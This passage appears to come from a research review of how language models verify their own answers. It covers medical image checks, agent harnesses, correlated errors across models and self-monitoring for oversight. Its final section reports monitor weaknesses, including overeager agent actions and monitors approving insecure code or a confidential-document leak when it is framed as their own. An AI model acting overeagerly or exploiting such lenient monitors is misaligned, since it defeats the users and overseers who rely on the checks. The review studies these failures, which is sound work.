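| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |

On average, the models favoured their own wrong answers by 17.6 points and their own right answers by 10.5. Jin and colleagues conclude that self-preference can't fully account for the effect on wrong answers, because the effect is 7.1 points stronger there than on right ones. That conclusion depends heavily on Gemma-4. Without it, the average difference is 3.3 points, and no single model's difference is statistically significant after correcting for testing six models.

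Favouring right answers isn't necessarily self-preference, though, because a model that reads a scan the same way twice will agree with its own answer whether the reading is right or wrong.

It isn't clear how far the effect extends beyond medical images. *Hard2Verify* (2025) compared how well three models, all now old, check difficult mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions. But GPT-5 also missed Gemini's errors most often, so those errors may simply have been more plausible.

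### Solving again, and looking again

Such lenient checking may occur because the proposed answer influences the checker, or because the checker isn't using the image properly. VeriMap tested a remedy for each problem.

In the terms of the software models, hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the question again removes the first call's influence on the second but leaves the same questions hard for both. As an earlier section reported, the new answer repeated the old error, or was compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. A stricter rescoring of 1,503 wrong answers found that 8.3% became right, 75.7% kept the same error or a compatible one, and 16.0% changed to a different error or had no clear outcome.

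Used alone, solving the problem again was a worse check than judging the answer directly. It accepted about 90% of wrong answers, because it rejects an answer only when the model gives a different one the second time. It also rejected only about 6% of right answers, so it works better as an extra filter. When the researchers applied it to answers that had already passed a direct check on one dataset, PMC-VQA, it rejected 10.5% of the wrong answers and 4.5% of the right ones.

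To test the second explanation, the researchers changed what the checker could see. Swapping in a similar image changed verdicts on wrong and right answers at nearly the same rate, as described earlier. They also tried directing the checker to the relevant part of the correct image, using 194 cases where the dataset marks that part with a box. Drawing the box on the image reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 points and of right answers by 6.4. Cropping the image to the box reduced acceptance of right answers more than wrong ones, by 23.8 points compared with 13.7. These results give little reason to expect a benefit, though with only 42 distinct images they can't rule out a modest one.

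In a further experiment, five models judged a proposed answer to whether the centre of a marked box lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. The researchers gave the models either no extra fact or one coordinate from the annotations. Without a coordinate, 48% of attempts produced a correct verdict. With the relevant coordinate (horizontal for left-or-right questions, vertical for upper-or-lower ones), 57% did. With the other coordinate, which was also correct but didn't help answer the question, 44% did.

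So relevant evidence helped, but additional evidence didn't. Even though the relevant coordinate settles the question, these models failed to give a correct verdict in 43% of attempts. That figure includes attempts that produced no usable verdict. Of the usable verdicts, 40% were wrong.

### Letting a measurement decide

Jin and colleagues built a procedure, MirageCheck, around these results. It replaces the general question "is this answer right?" with a small visual question that separates two possible answers. Suppose a chest X-ray shows fluid as a white area on the right-hand side of the picture. X-rays appear as if the patient were facing the viewer, so the fluid is in the patient's left lung. A model has answered "right lung" because it misjudged where the white area was, and a direct check has accepted the answer. MirageCheck then works as follows:

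1. The model answers the original question again without seeing its first answer, to produce a rival. Here the rival is "left lung".
2. Without the image, the model turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question (Contrast). On which side of the picture is the white area?
3. A fresh call receives the image and this question but neither answer, and records what it sees (Measure). It records "the right-hand side".
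4. Another call receives the recorded observation and both answers in random order, without the image, and picks the answer that the observation supports (Bind). It picks "left lung", so the program withdraws its acceptance of "right lung".

The rival answer doesn't get a vote. It only determines what to measure, so a wrong rival can still lead to a useful question.

The procedure would not catch every version of this mistake. If the model saw the white area correctly but forgot how X-rays are displayed, the measurement would again be "the right-hand side", and the last call could again match that to "right lung". Measuring helps when the model misreads the picture, but a false belief about what the picture means can return when the model interprets the measurement.

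The table shows average results for MirageCheck and the simpler checks across the six models and five datasets. The last column is calculated from the published balanced accuracies, which average the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-Grounded Verification for judging agents that browse the web, use a desktop or control a robot. The checker first describes what success would look like, then judges the agent's work against that description. It detected up to 25 percentage points more failures than a direct check.

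| Check | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the answer directly | 71.0% | 18.6% |
| Solve again with the answer hidden | 89.9% | 5.6% |
| Self-Grounded Verification | 59.4% | 26.1% |
| MirageCheck | 44.8% | 35.5% |

MirageCheck accepted 14.6 percentage points fewer wrong answers than Self-Grounded Verification, the best of the alternatives. (The paper's breakdown by dataset gives a larger difference of 19.4 points.) But it also rejected more than a third of right answers, nearly twice as many as a direct check did. The models got most questions wrong to begin with. At the 41% starting accuracy of the feedback experiment below, about 45% of the answers that pass a direct check would be right, compared with about 50% of those that pass MirageCheck.

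On PMC-VQA, MirageCheck still withdrew a larger share of the mistaken acceptances (44%) than of the correct ones (19%). False acceptance fell from 72.5% to 40.3%, while the share of right answers rejected rose from 14.8% to 31.4%. The ratio between the shares withdrawn, a little over two to one, is about the same as for solving again as a filter, but MirageCheck withdrew about four times as many acceptances.

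In an experiment that removed parts of the procedure, most of the benefit came from asking a narrower question and acting on the result. On a subset of another dataset, the full version accepted 53.0% of wrong answers, compared with 72.4% without the contrast step and 68.8% without either the measuring or the binding step. Hiding information mattered much less. False acceptance rose by 3.0 points when the measuring call's input included both answers. It rose by 1.1 points, which could be chance, when the binding call's input indicated which answer was the original.

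MirageCheck makes about nine model calls per question, so a fair comparison is with nine ordinary calls. In the researchers' test, a vote among nine direct verdicts accepted 76.0% of wrong answers, while MirageCheck accepted 55.8% on the same cases. But they ran the nine at temperature zero, where repeated verdicts hardly vary, and nobody has shown that MirageCheck beats nine varied samples. Also, fewer than half of the sampled cases received a verdict from every method in the comparison.

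### Errors locked in by feedback

A false acceptance does more damage if the program uses the verdict to guide the next attempt. Jin and colleagues ran a five-round loop in which the checker judged the current answer and the generator received the checker's verdict and explanation in its next call. Each method started from the same 6,000 answers.

| | Direct check | MirageCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers at the start | 41.2% | 41.2% |
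| Right answers after five rounds | 38.6% | 41.3% |
| Initially wrong answers accepted at least once | 87.7% | 42.7% |

With direct checks, between 67% and 96% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had been accepted when the loop ended. At most 5.9% became right. The 87.7% figure looks worse than it is, because more rounds give an error more chances to pass. If each of five rounds independently had a 71% chance of accepting an error, 99.8% of errors would pass at least once.

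MirageCheck cut these acceptances by half, but accuracy barely changed. A model that misread a scan may have no better answer to give, even when told that its first one was wrong. MirageCheck also failed for one of the six models, MedGemma, whose false acceptances rose on three of the five datasets. The fall in accuracy under direct checks may be partly due to the prompt, which asked for "a corrected answer" whatever the verdict. That could lead a model to change answers that were right.

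Text problems show a similar drift. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), which covers mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the checker rejected fewer wrong answers and accepted more of them as the rounds went on. Part of this comes from selection, because the problems still in the loop after several rounds were the harder ones.

### What a checker with the same weights can add

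Despite these results, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *VeriHarness* that a model can usefully check its own work, because a checker with the same weights as the generator can have four things the generator lacked: competing answers to compare, a narrower task, new evidence, and stored knowledge of what tends to go wrong.

Competing answers help because the places where they differ are good places to look for mistakes. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) gives an example from a mathematics competition. Gemini 1.5 Pro produced 200 solutions to one problem. The correct answer was 601, which only one solution reached, while 124 solutions gave the answer 1. A vote would therefore return 1. But when the same model scored the solutions for correctness, it gave the one that reached 601 an average score of 0.98 and those that reached 1 an average of 0.36.

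That is one selected problem, and the gains over whole benchmarks were smaller. On 500 competition problems, voting got 460 right and scoring solutions one at a time got 457. Having the model compare the best-scoring solutions and decide which was right wherever they differed raised this to 467. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage with newer models. Comparing solutions in pairs improved accuracy by up to 10% over scoring each alone. They argue that scores given in isolation have no fixed scale, so a plausible wrong solution can easily score high. But comparison only ranks the solutions, so if they all contain the same error, the top-ranked one will too.

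Narrowing the task can make checking worse. When Zhao and colleagues split solutions into pieces and checked each piece in a separate conversation, the share of wrong solutions accepted on competition problems rose from 17% to 23%. Splitting a solution can remove the context that the checker needs to see the mistake. The contrast step in MirageCheck also narrows the task, but it keeps the one distinction that decides between two answers.

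Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied checking with fresh evidence in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, using ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. They rebuilt the state of the computer at the moment each agent first had a complete solution, and ran the official test on it. The agents then checked their work in 99.5% of cases, by running tests or inspecting files. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the last, a much better result than the medical feedback loop achieved.

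The quality of the evidence depended on which checks the agents chose. The agents detected 61.4% of wrong solutions, and only 51.5% of the solutions that passed their checks were right. When a check reported an error, the report was correct 92.7% of the time, but the agents repaired just under half of the errors they correctly detected.

### VeriHarness and its parts

VeriHarness, a program built around an unchanged model, combines all four advantages. It starts with ten attempts at the same task, usually a report, spreadsheet or piece of code that depends on many source files. One call to the model, the resolver, finds claims on which the attempts differ and checks them against the files. A separate call, the challenger, looks for ways the claims the attempts share could be wrong. A third call reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and revises it. Eighteen short guides written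 by people, called skills, cover tasks such as reading a workbook's formulas or checking that a growth rate covers the years in its label.

In the researchers' worked example, the task is to find the revenue stated in a company's final report. Two attempts cite a draft and give 100 million dollars, and a third cites the final report and gives 120 million dollars. The resolver checks the version history and settles on 120 million. All three attempts agree on dollars, so comparing them can't reveal that the currency is wrong. The challenger finds in the source file that the figure is in euros.

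Zhang and colleagues tested the program on five benchmarks, with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each checking its own work. Compared with a single attempt, the program raised the average score by 6.2 points for Gemini and 6.4 for Claude. Language models graded some of the work, and they could favour polished revisions. But one benchmark compares spreadsheet cells with a reference workbook, and scores there rose by 4.9 points for Gemini and 4.2 for Claude.

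The table shows what happened when the researchers removed one part at a time.

| Version | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Full program | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| No resolver | 50.0 | 52.6 |
| No skills | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| No challenger | 51.5 | 54.3 |
| Resolver and challenger in one context | 52.6 | 55.3 |

Removing the step that resolves disagreements lowered the score most, by about 3.5 points. Removing the skills lowered it by a little over 2 points, removing the challenger by a little under 2, and no longer keeping the two investigations apart by 0.8. Because people wrote the skills, the version without them is the better measure of what a model can do with its own attempts and the source files, and it still gained about 4 points.

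Every version in the table had access to evidence, so the table doesn't show how much evidence helps. Comparing two of the study's simpler methods comes close to isolating its effect. A judge that read all ten attempts and picked the one it considered best scored 47.3 with Gemini and 50.6 with Claude. Giving the same judge the files and tools raised these scores to 49.4 and 51.6. When VeriHarness also had to pick an attempt without revising it, it scored 51.6 and 53.7, so access to evidence accounts for at most about half of its advantage over a single attempt. Always picking the actual best of the ten would have scored about 63 with either model, so all of these methods missed most of the possible gain.

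The program helped much less with errors that all ten attempts shared. On a benchmark of banking, legal and consulting tasks, when all ten of Claude's attempts agreed on a value, the graders marked it wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right for 74% of the claims, but the most common value was right for only 47%. Using VeriHarness to pick an attempt raised the score by 6.1 points on tasks where the ten answers differed and by 0.6 points where they were the same.

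The challenger was supposed to close this gap. It never rejected a correct shared claim, but it also failed to reject many shared errors. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked an intermediate result, found it correct, and missed an error in a later step. Zhang and colleagues observe that the checker tends to stop at the same point as the attempts.

Outside information can teach Claude to look further. In another experiment, it revised the skills after seeing which of its checked answers the graders had marked wrong. On new tasks, scores with the revised skills were 6.8 points higher than with the originals on one benchmark and 3.7 points higher on another. Claude developed the skills for each benchmark in a separate run, and both versions came to include a warning against treating a recalculation as confirmation just because it matches the attempts. Rovai's paired counts of objects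 in orbit failed in this way.

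## Comparing a different representation with a different model

A developer who doubts a model's checks of its own work can also have another model check it. In the programming experiments described earlier, mixing models produced more than twice the gain of mixing languages. Unlike a paraphrase or drawing made by the first model, a second model's interpretation of the problem doesn't depend on the first model's. But the second model is a good checker only if it fails on different cases, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

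### Shared mistakes across models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Stanford's Helm (71 models) and one run by Hugging Face (349 models). For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched. Random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time on Helm and 12.7% on Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options. The observed averages were 60% and 42.3%.

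More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. On Helm, a regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both miss. This rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, while coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, the same rise in accuracy adds about 5 points, a shared company adds 7 and a shared architecture adds 8. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the Helm questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

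Some shared errors are faults in the test. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option that the answer key marked wrong. Six of the seven had a wrong answer key or more than one right option. Such questions are rare, but better models make fewer real errors, so faulty questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors. This could partly explain why more accurate models share more of their errors.

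The answer options themselves can also lead models to agree. When Bradley gave GPT-4o only the options, without the question, it still strongly favoured some of them. Open questions don't list options, so figures from multiple-choice tests may overstate how often two models would give the same wrong answer in free text.

Newer evidence still shows heavy overlap in models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

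These figures don't directly give the share of errors that a second model would miss. If the second model solves the problem again and a program compares the answers, an error passes only when both models are wrong in the same way:

false acceptance rate = P(checker also wrong, given that the generator is wrong) × P(same wrong answer, given that both are wrong)

Kim and colleagues measured only the last of these probabilities. A more accurate checker will usually be wrong on fewer of the generator's errors, even if its remaining mistakes match the generator's more often. Suppose a weak checker is wrong on 70% of the generator's errors and gives the same wrong answer in 55% of those cases, so it passes 38.5% of the errors. A stronger checker that is wrong on 50% and gives the same wrong answer in 70% of those cases passes 35%. The stronger checker is still better, but by much less than the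 difference in accuracy suggests.

### Measuring similarity beyond chance

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore devised chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

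CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The score is 0 when the models agree as much as they would by chance, negative when they agree less, and at most 1.

Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right and model B gets 70 right. If their errors are unrelated, both should be right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. Each question has three wrong options, so their wrong answers should match on a third of that 6%, or 2% of all questions. The expected agreement is therefore 56% + 2% = 58%.

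Now suppose both models are right on 65 questions and both are wrong on 15, and they give the same wrong answer to 10 of those 15. They agree on 75% of the questions, so the score is (0.75 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.40. If all 15 pairs of wrong answers had differed, the score would be only 0.17. An older measure called error consistency depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so it is 0.47 in both cases. But a program that compares the models' answers would catch all 15 shared failures if the wrong answers all differed, and only five if 10 of them matched.

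The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to each option. Observed agreement is the chance that two answers, one drawn from each model's probabilities, would match. If one model gives two options 51% and 49% and another gives them 49% and 51%, their top answers differ, but CAPA treats the models as almost identical.

Like the phi coefficient, CAPA rises when some cases are harder than others. The two unrelated solvers in the first section's example of easy and hard cases would have a CAPA of about 0.13 on four-option questions.

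### Judges and models that resemble them

Similarity between models also affects how they judge each other. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company and graded the other models against its answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because shared wrong answers were marked right. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because their right answers were marked wrong on questions the judge had got wrong.

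Goel and colleagues had nine models read free-text answers from 39 models to MMLU-Pro questions and judge whether each answer was correct, without seeing the right answers. They measured how similar the models were separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

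The share of a model's answers that a judge accepted correlated with the model's similarity to the judge, at 0.84 on average. Much of this reflects accuracy, because good models resemble good judges and also deserve higher scores. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The scores count both right and wrong answers that the judge accepted, so they don't directly show how many errors each judge missed. Still, the correlations suggest that judges are lenient towards models that make similar mistakes, though less so than towards their own answers.

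Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar errors. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Average CAPA rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. The newest of these models is nearly two years old, and the study doesn't establish what causes the convergence. If it has continued, switching to another leading model gives less protection against shared errors than it once did.

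### Checks by the same model, a relative and an outsider

Lu and colleagues compared three kinds of checker: the model that produced the answer (the generator), another model from its family, and a model from a different family. They scored each pairing of generator and checker by verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the generator's accuracy. This is the expected improvement in accuracy from generating new answers until the checker accepts one. The researchers confirmed this with 144 pairings. Verifier gain predicted the real improvement better with a limit of ten attempts than with a limit of three, as expected for a measure that assumes unlimited attempts.

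Across 37 models and nine kinds of task, gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when a model from another family checked them. The contrast was sharpest for the strongest reasoning models, Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models, which gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Training for reasoning seems to contribute to this, because it made the Qwen3 models accept more of their own wrong answers, even though it raised their accuracy by an average of 35.4%. It also made them better at checking answers from other families.

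One explanation is that these models already check their work while solving, and so have already fixed the errors they can easily see. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. They also searched for "wait" and "mistake", so these figures probably include some remarks that are not checks.

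Arithmetic also plays a part. Verifier gain can never exceed the share of answers that the generator gets wrong, so a strong generator leaves little room for improvement. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them:

| Generator's accuracy | Right answers accepted, per 100 | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 | Share of accepted answers that is right | Verifier gain |
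|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 10 | 81.8% | 31.8 points |
| 90% | 81 | 2 | 97.6% | 7.6 points |

This checker is fully independent, yet its gain is four times as large with the weaker generator. In the study, a strong model's cross-family figure is an average over generators from other families, many of them weaker than the model itself. Part of the advantage of cross-family checking could therefore come from work that is easier to check.

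The false acceptance rates don't depend on that arithmetic, and they support the same conclusion. Better solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own model family than weaker solvers did, but slightly fewer from other families. In a smaller experiment with 12 models, checkers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. However, a strong model's errors may still be harder for any checker to spot. Finding the best checker for a particular generator would require testing different checkers on the same set of that generator's answers.

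Gains were larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Rewording can leave a model's false belief in place, but a second model may know the correct fact.

### Experiments that vary both

Few experiments vary the form and the model in one design at equal cost, and the closest ones use old or small models.

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied error detection, the most relevant outcome here. In one example, GPT-3.5 repeatedly said that 3691 was not a prime number, but answered correctly when asked whether "the number 3691" is prime. The study compared three ways of finding such errors: asking GPT-3.5 the same question ten times, asking it ten rewordings, and putting the original question and the ten rewordings to a second model. The table gives the chance that each method ranks a wrong answer as more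 suspect than a right one.

| Method | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same wording | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Same model, reworded | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Guanaco-33B, original and reworded | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Falcon-7B, original and reworded | 0.830 | 0.675 |

Rewording beat plain repetition on both sets of questions. Changing the model as well helped further on one set but hurt on the other, where GPT-3.5 was strong compared with the second models. On yes-or-no questions about US senators, rewording caught 97% of the wrong answers, while Guanaco caught only 46% because it often declined to answer. But the right answer to all of those questions was "no", so a rewording that merely pushed GPT-3.5 towards "no" would have appeared to catch errors very well.

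In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, Rosales and Miret (2025) collected three votes on each yes-or-no question, either from three models answering one wording or from one model answering three wordings written by GPT-3.5. The table gives the accuracy of the votes. Its last two columns summarise the results for the three models in each group.

| Models and questions | Three models, one wording | One model, three wordings: average | One model, three wordings: best |
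|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, BoolQ | 77.3% | 72.3% | 77.9% |
| GPT, PubMedQA | 92.8% | 86.7% | 99.8% |
| GPT, StrategyQA | 68.0% | 62.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama, BoolQ | 51.2% | 50.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama, PubMedQA | 41.8% | 38.8% | 73.0% |
| Llama, StrategyQA | 54.2% | 53.6% | 55.5% |

Rosales and Miret conclude that varying the wording works better than mixing models. They compared each vote with its own best member, which puts mixed models at a disadvantage, because a vote that combines GPT-4 with two weaker models will easily fall short of GPT-4. In all six rows of the table, mixing models beats the average model voting across three wordings but loses to the best model doing the same. Which method is better therefore depends on whether the developer already knows which model is best. A developer who knew could often have skipped the vote, since GPT-4, asked once in the original wording, scored 80.4%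 on BoolQ and 74.9% on StrategyQA, more than either kind of vote.

Some of the Llama scores are below 50% because the program counted an answer as wrong if it could not find a clear "yes" or "no". Part of the difference between methods may therefore come from how clearly the models answered.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares changing the persona with changing the model. The researchers took votes among 2 to 16 calls on seven benchmarks, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The calls could differ in assigned persona (such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician), in model, in both or in neither. The last two columns of the table cover only ARC, a set of school science questions. "Variety" estimates how many distinct directions the written responses take, and a value of 1 means they are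 all alike.

| What differs between calls | Best vote, seven benchmarks | Vote on ARC | Variety on ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.5% | 81.3% | 1.20 |
| Persona | 66.0% | 81.5% | 1.35 |
| Model | 71.5% | 83.8% | 1.25 |
| Both | 76.9% | 87.5% | 1.52 |

Personas made the responses look more varied than different models did, but improved accuracy much less. This is the clearest direct evidence in favour of changing the model, and another case where how different the responses looked was a poor guide to their errors. However, a persona leaves the problem unchanged, so the result may not carry over to images or code. The first two rows also average over three models used separately, so the mixture may have gained partly because every vote included the best of the three.

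Whether a group of models beats its best member depends on which models are in it. *Diversity Matters* (Tong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combined models that answer questions about images. A vote among four models from different families got 63.8% right, compared with 61.3% for the best of the four, but a vote among four Qwen models got 68.8%, compared with 69.9% for the best of them. Family is only one possible reason for the different results, because the Qwen models ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters and the weaker ones could have outvoted the stronger ones. Using the answer from whichever model was most consistent across its own repeated samples beat the best member in both groups, with 66.6% for the mixed group and 71.7% for the Qwen group.

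Changing a checker's instructions can sometimes substitute for using a stronger model. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found that small models often repeated a proof's faulty reasoning, or silently filled its gaps, and then accepted the proof. One remedy was to tell the model to repair the proof, and to reject the original if the repair was more than trivial. The final method used 12 calls, five with a general prompt and seven with specialised ones, and accepted a proof if at least eight of the calls accepted it. On one set of olympiad-level proofs, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, above GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main comparison is between 12 calls and one, so some of the gain may come from the extra calls.

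Together, these experiments suggest that changing the model works better than rewording, provided the second model is about as good as the first. If the second model is weaker, rewording can be the better choice.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Redrawing charts raised one measure of error detection by about 0.10. In a separate study, mixing models achieved 0.44 of the possible gain from voting, compared with 0.27 when using one model. These results don't show which method is better, because the studies used different measures, tasks and baselines.

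A fair test would begin with one generator's answers to cases with known solutions. The generator would check them in the original form and in a new form, and a second model would do the same. Comparing the other three checks with the generator's check in the original form would show what a new form adds, what a new model adds, and whether a new form still helps with a different model. It might, since personas added half a point to the best vote with one model and more than five points with a mixture of models.

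All four checks should use the same number of calls, including any used to write a paraphrase or draw a picture. If one model costs much more per call, the test should also compare the checks at equal cost.

The second model should also be about as accurate as the generator on these tasks, because a better model will catch more errors even if its failures are no more independent. Repeating the test with the roles reversed would help distinguish a better checker from a more independent one. The instructions should be matched just as carefully. Naik and colleagues found that one prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, while the average gap between the best and worst of their checkers was about 11 points.

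The checks should also reject the same share of right answers for a fair comparison of the errors they miss. Suppose a generator gives 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones. A reworded check passes 50% of the wrong answers and rejects 5% of the right ones, while a second model passes 35% of the wrong answers and rejects 20% of the right ones. The second model stops 30 more errors but also rejects 120 more right answers. The reworded check might stop as many errors if it were strict enough to reject 20% of the right answers too.

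Finally, the experiment has to test all four checks on the same errors, because difficulty affects how alike models are. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that models' internal activations resemble one another most on the problems they fail. An experimenter could grade each case's difficulty by how many models outside the comparison fail it, then compare the four checks within each grade. Sorting the errors into misreadings and slips would show whether a second model helps mainly by reading the problem separately.

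Such a test needs many cases. A generator that is right 95% of the time must answer 4,000 questions to produce 200 errors. Even then, if two checks each miss about half of the errors, chance alone could easily make their measured miss rates differ by as much as 10 percentage points, unless the analysis pairs their verdicts case by case.

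## What follows for systems in which a model monitors its own output

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for them to check unaided. Most proposals have AI systems do part of the checking, and often the checker is another call to the model that did the work.

One reason is volume. By October 2025, the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's coding tool Codex was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). Another reason is that people stop paying attention. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. Anthropic also slipped one dangerous command into each of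 1,053 paid testers' sessions. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while an automatic reviewer stopped 89%. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects.

Using the same model also saves computation, because a program that asks a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse the computation already spent on the text, as *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) notes. Few models can judge the work of the strongest ones, and *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can still review itself when no stronger judge is available. A reviewer also needs access to files, tools and private code that a company may not want to send to another developer's model.

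The drawback is that one model's blind spots can affect every stage. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if a single family of models writes, defends and tests a piece of software, some flaws will get past all three stages. Switching to another leading model may remove only part of this risk, since capable models tend to make similar errors.

### What the reviewer sees

In the simplest design, the model criticises its answer before releasing it. It sees the problem, its reasoning and its answer in their original form. Reasoning models also recheck their work as they go. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to classify these rechecks in solutions to mathematics problems and found that 85–95% only confirmed an earlier step. Many of those steps were presumably right, so the figure is better evidence of wasted effort than of missed errors.

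Codex's reviewer checks a finished code change, and it can read the rest of the code and run programs. OpenAI found that this access helped a GPT-5 reviewer catch more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms than seeing the change alone. The generator and the reviewer are the same model with different tasks. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that Codex writes by itself. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people.

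Those figures cover only the problems that the reviewer noticed. In another test, the reviewer found a larger share of the known problems in human-written code than in Codex's code. But an earlier review model had reported those known problems, and people had then confirmed them, so the test excludes any error that the earlier model missed. Trębacz and colleagues see no sign so far that using the same model has meaningfully weakened oversight, but they acknowledge having no clean, direct way to measure this effect.

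A separate instance can also review an agent's actions before they happen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Hiding the explanations keeps the agent from persuading the reviewer to make a bad decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool output, the reviewer did worse on a test of overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user authorised. When Anthropic hid the user's messages as well, the reviewer missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

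This reviewer missed about nine (17%) of 52 real overeager actions. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a code change has not necessarily authorised it to overwrite the change's history. Hiding the agent's reasoning doesn't prevent this kind of misinterpretation, because the agent and the reviewer both have to interpret the user's request, and both can read it too broadly.

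The reviewer decides in two passes. A quick first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass uses the same information to reconsider whatever the first one flagged. The second pass reduced false alarms on ordinary actions from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

The reviewer's verdict can serve as the reward in training. In the method Dash and colleagues studied, a model writes a response and then judges it against a checklist. For each judgment, it sees the request, the response and a single requirement. Training then makes highly scored responses more likely.

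### Judging an action the model has just taken

Khullar and colleagues measured how a monitor's judgement of an action changes when only the action's position in the conversation changes. Ten models rated the correctness or risk of code patches, emails and other actions. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, it appeared as the model's own previous turn, or the model produced and rated it in a single response.

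The models judged identical actions to be safer and more correct when they appeared as the model's own. In one experiment, a monitor was five times as likely to approve insecure code when it appeared as the monitor's own. Models had written the code after following instructions planted in the project's files. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction.

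The bias was strongest when a model judged something it had just produced, and it often disappeared when another model's action was put in the same position. This may explain why Song found no clear benefit from a new session, since the model had not made the errors in that experiment. An explicit label had little effect. In a new conversation, telling a model that it had written a patch usually changed the average score it gave by less than half a point out of 10. Chae and colleagues also found modest effects when they labelled stories and research proposals.

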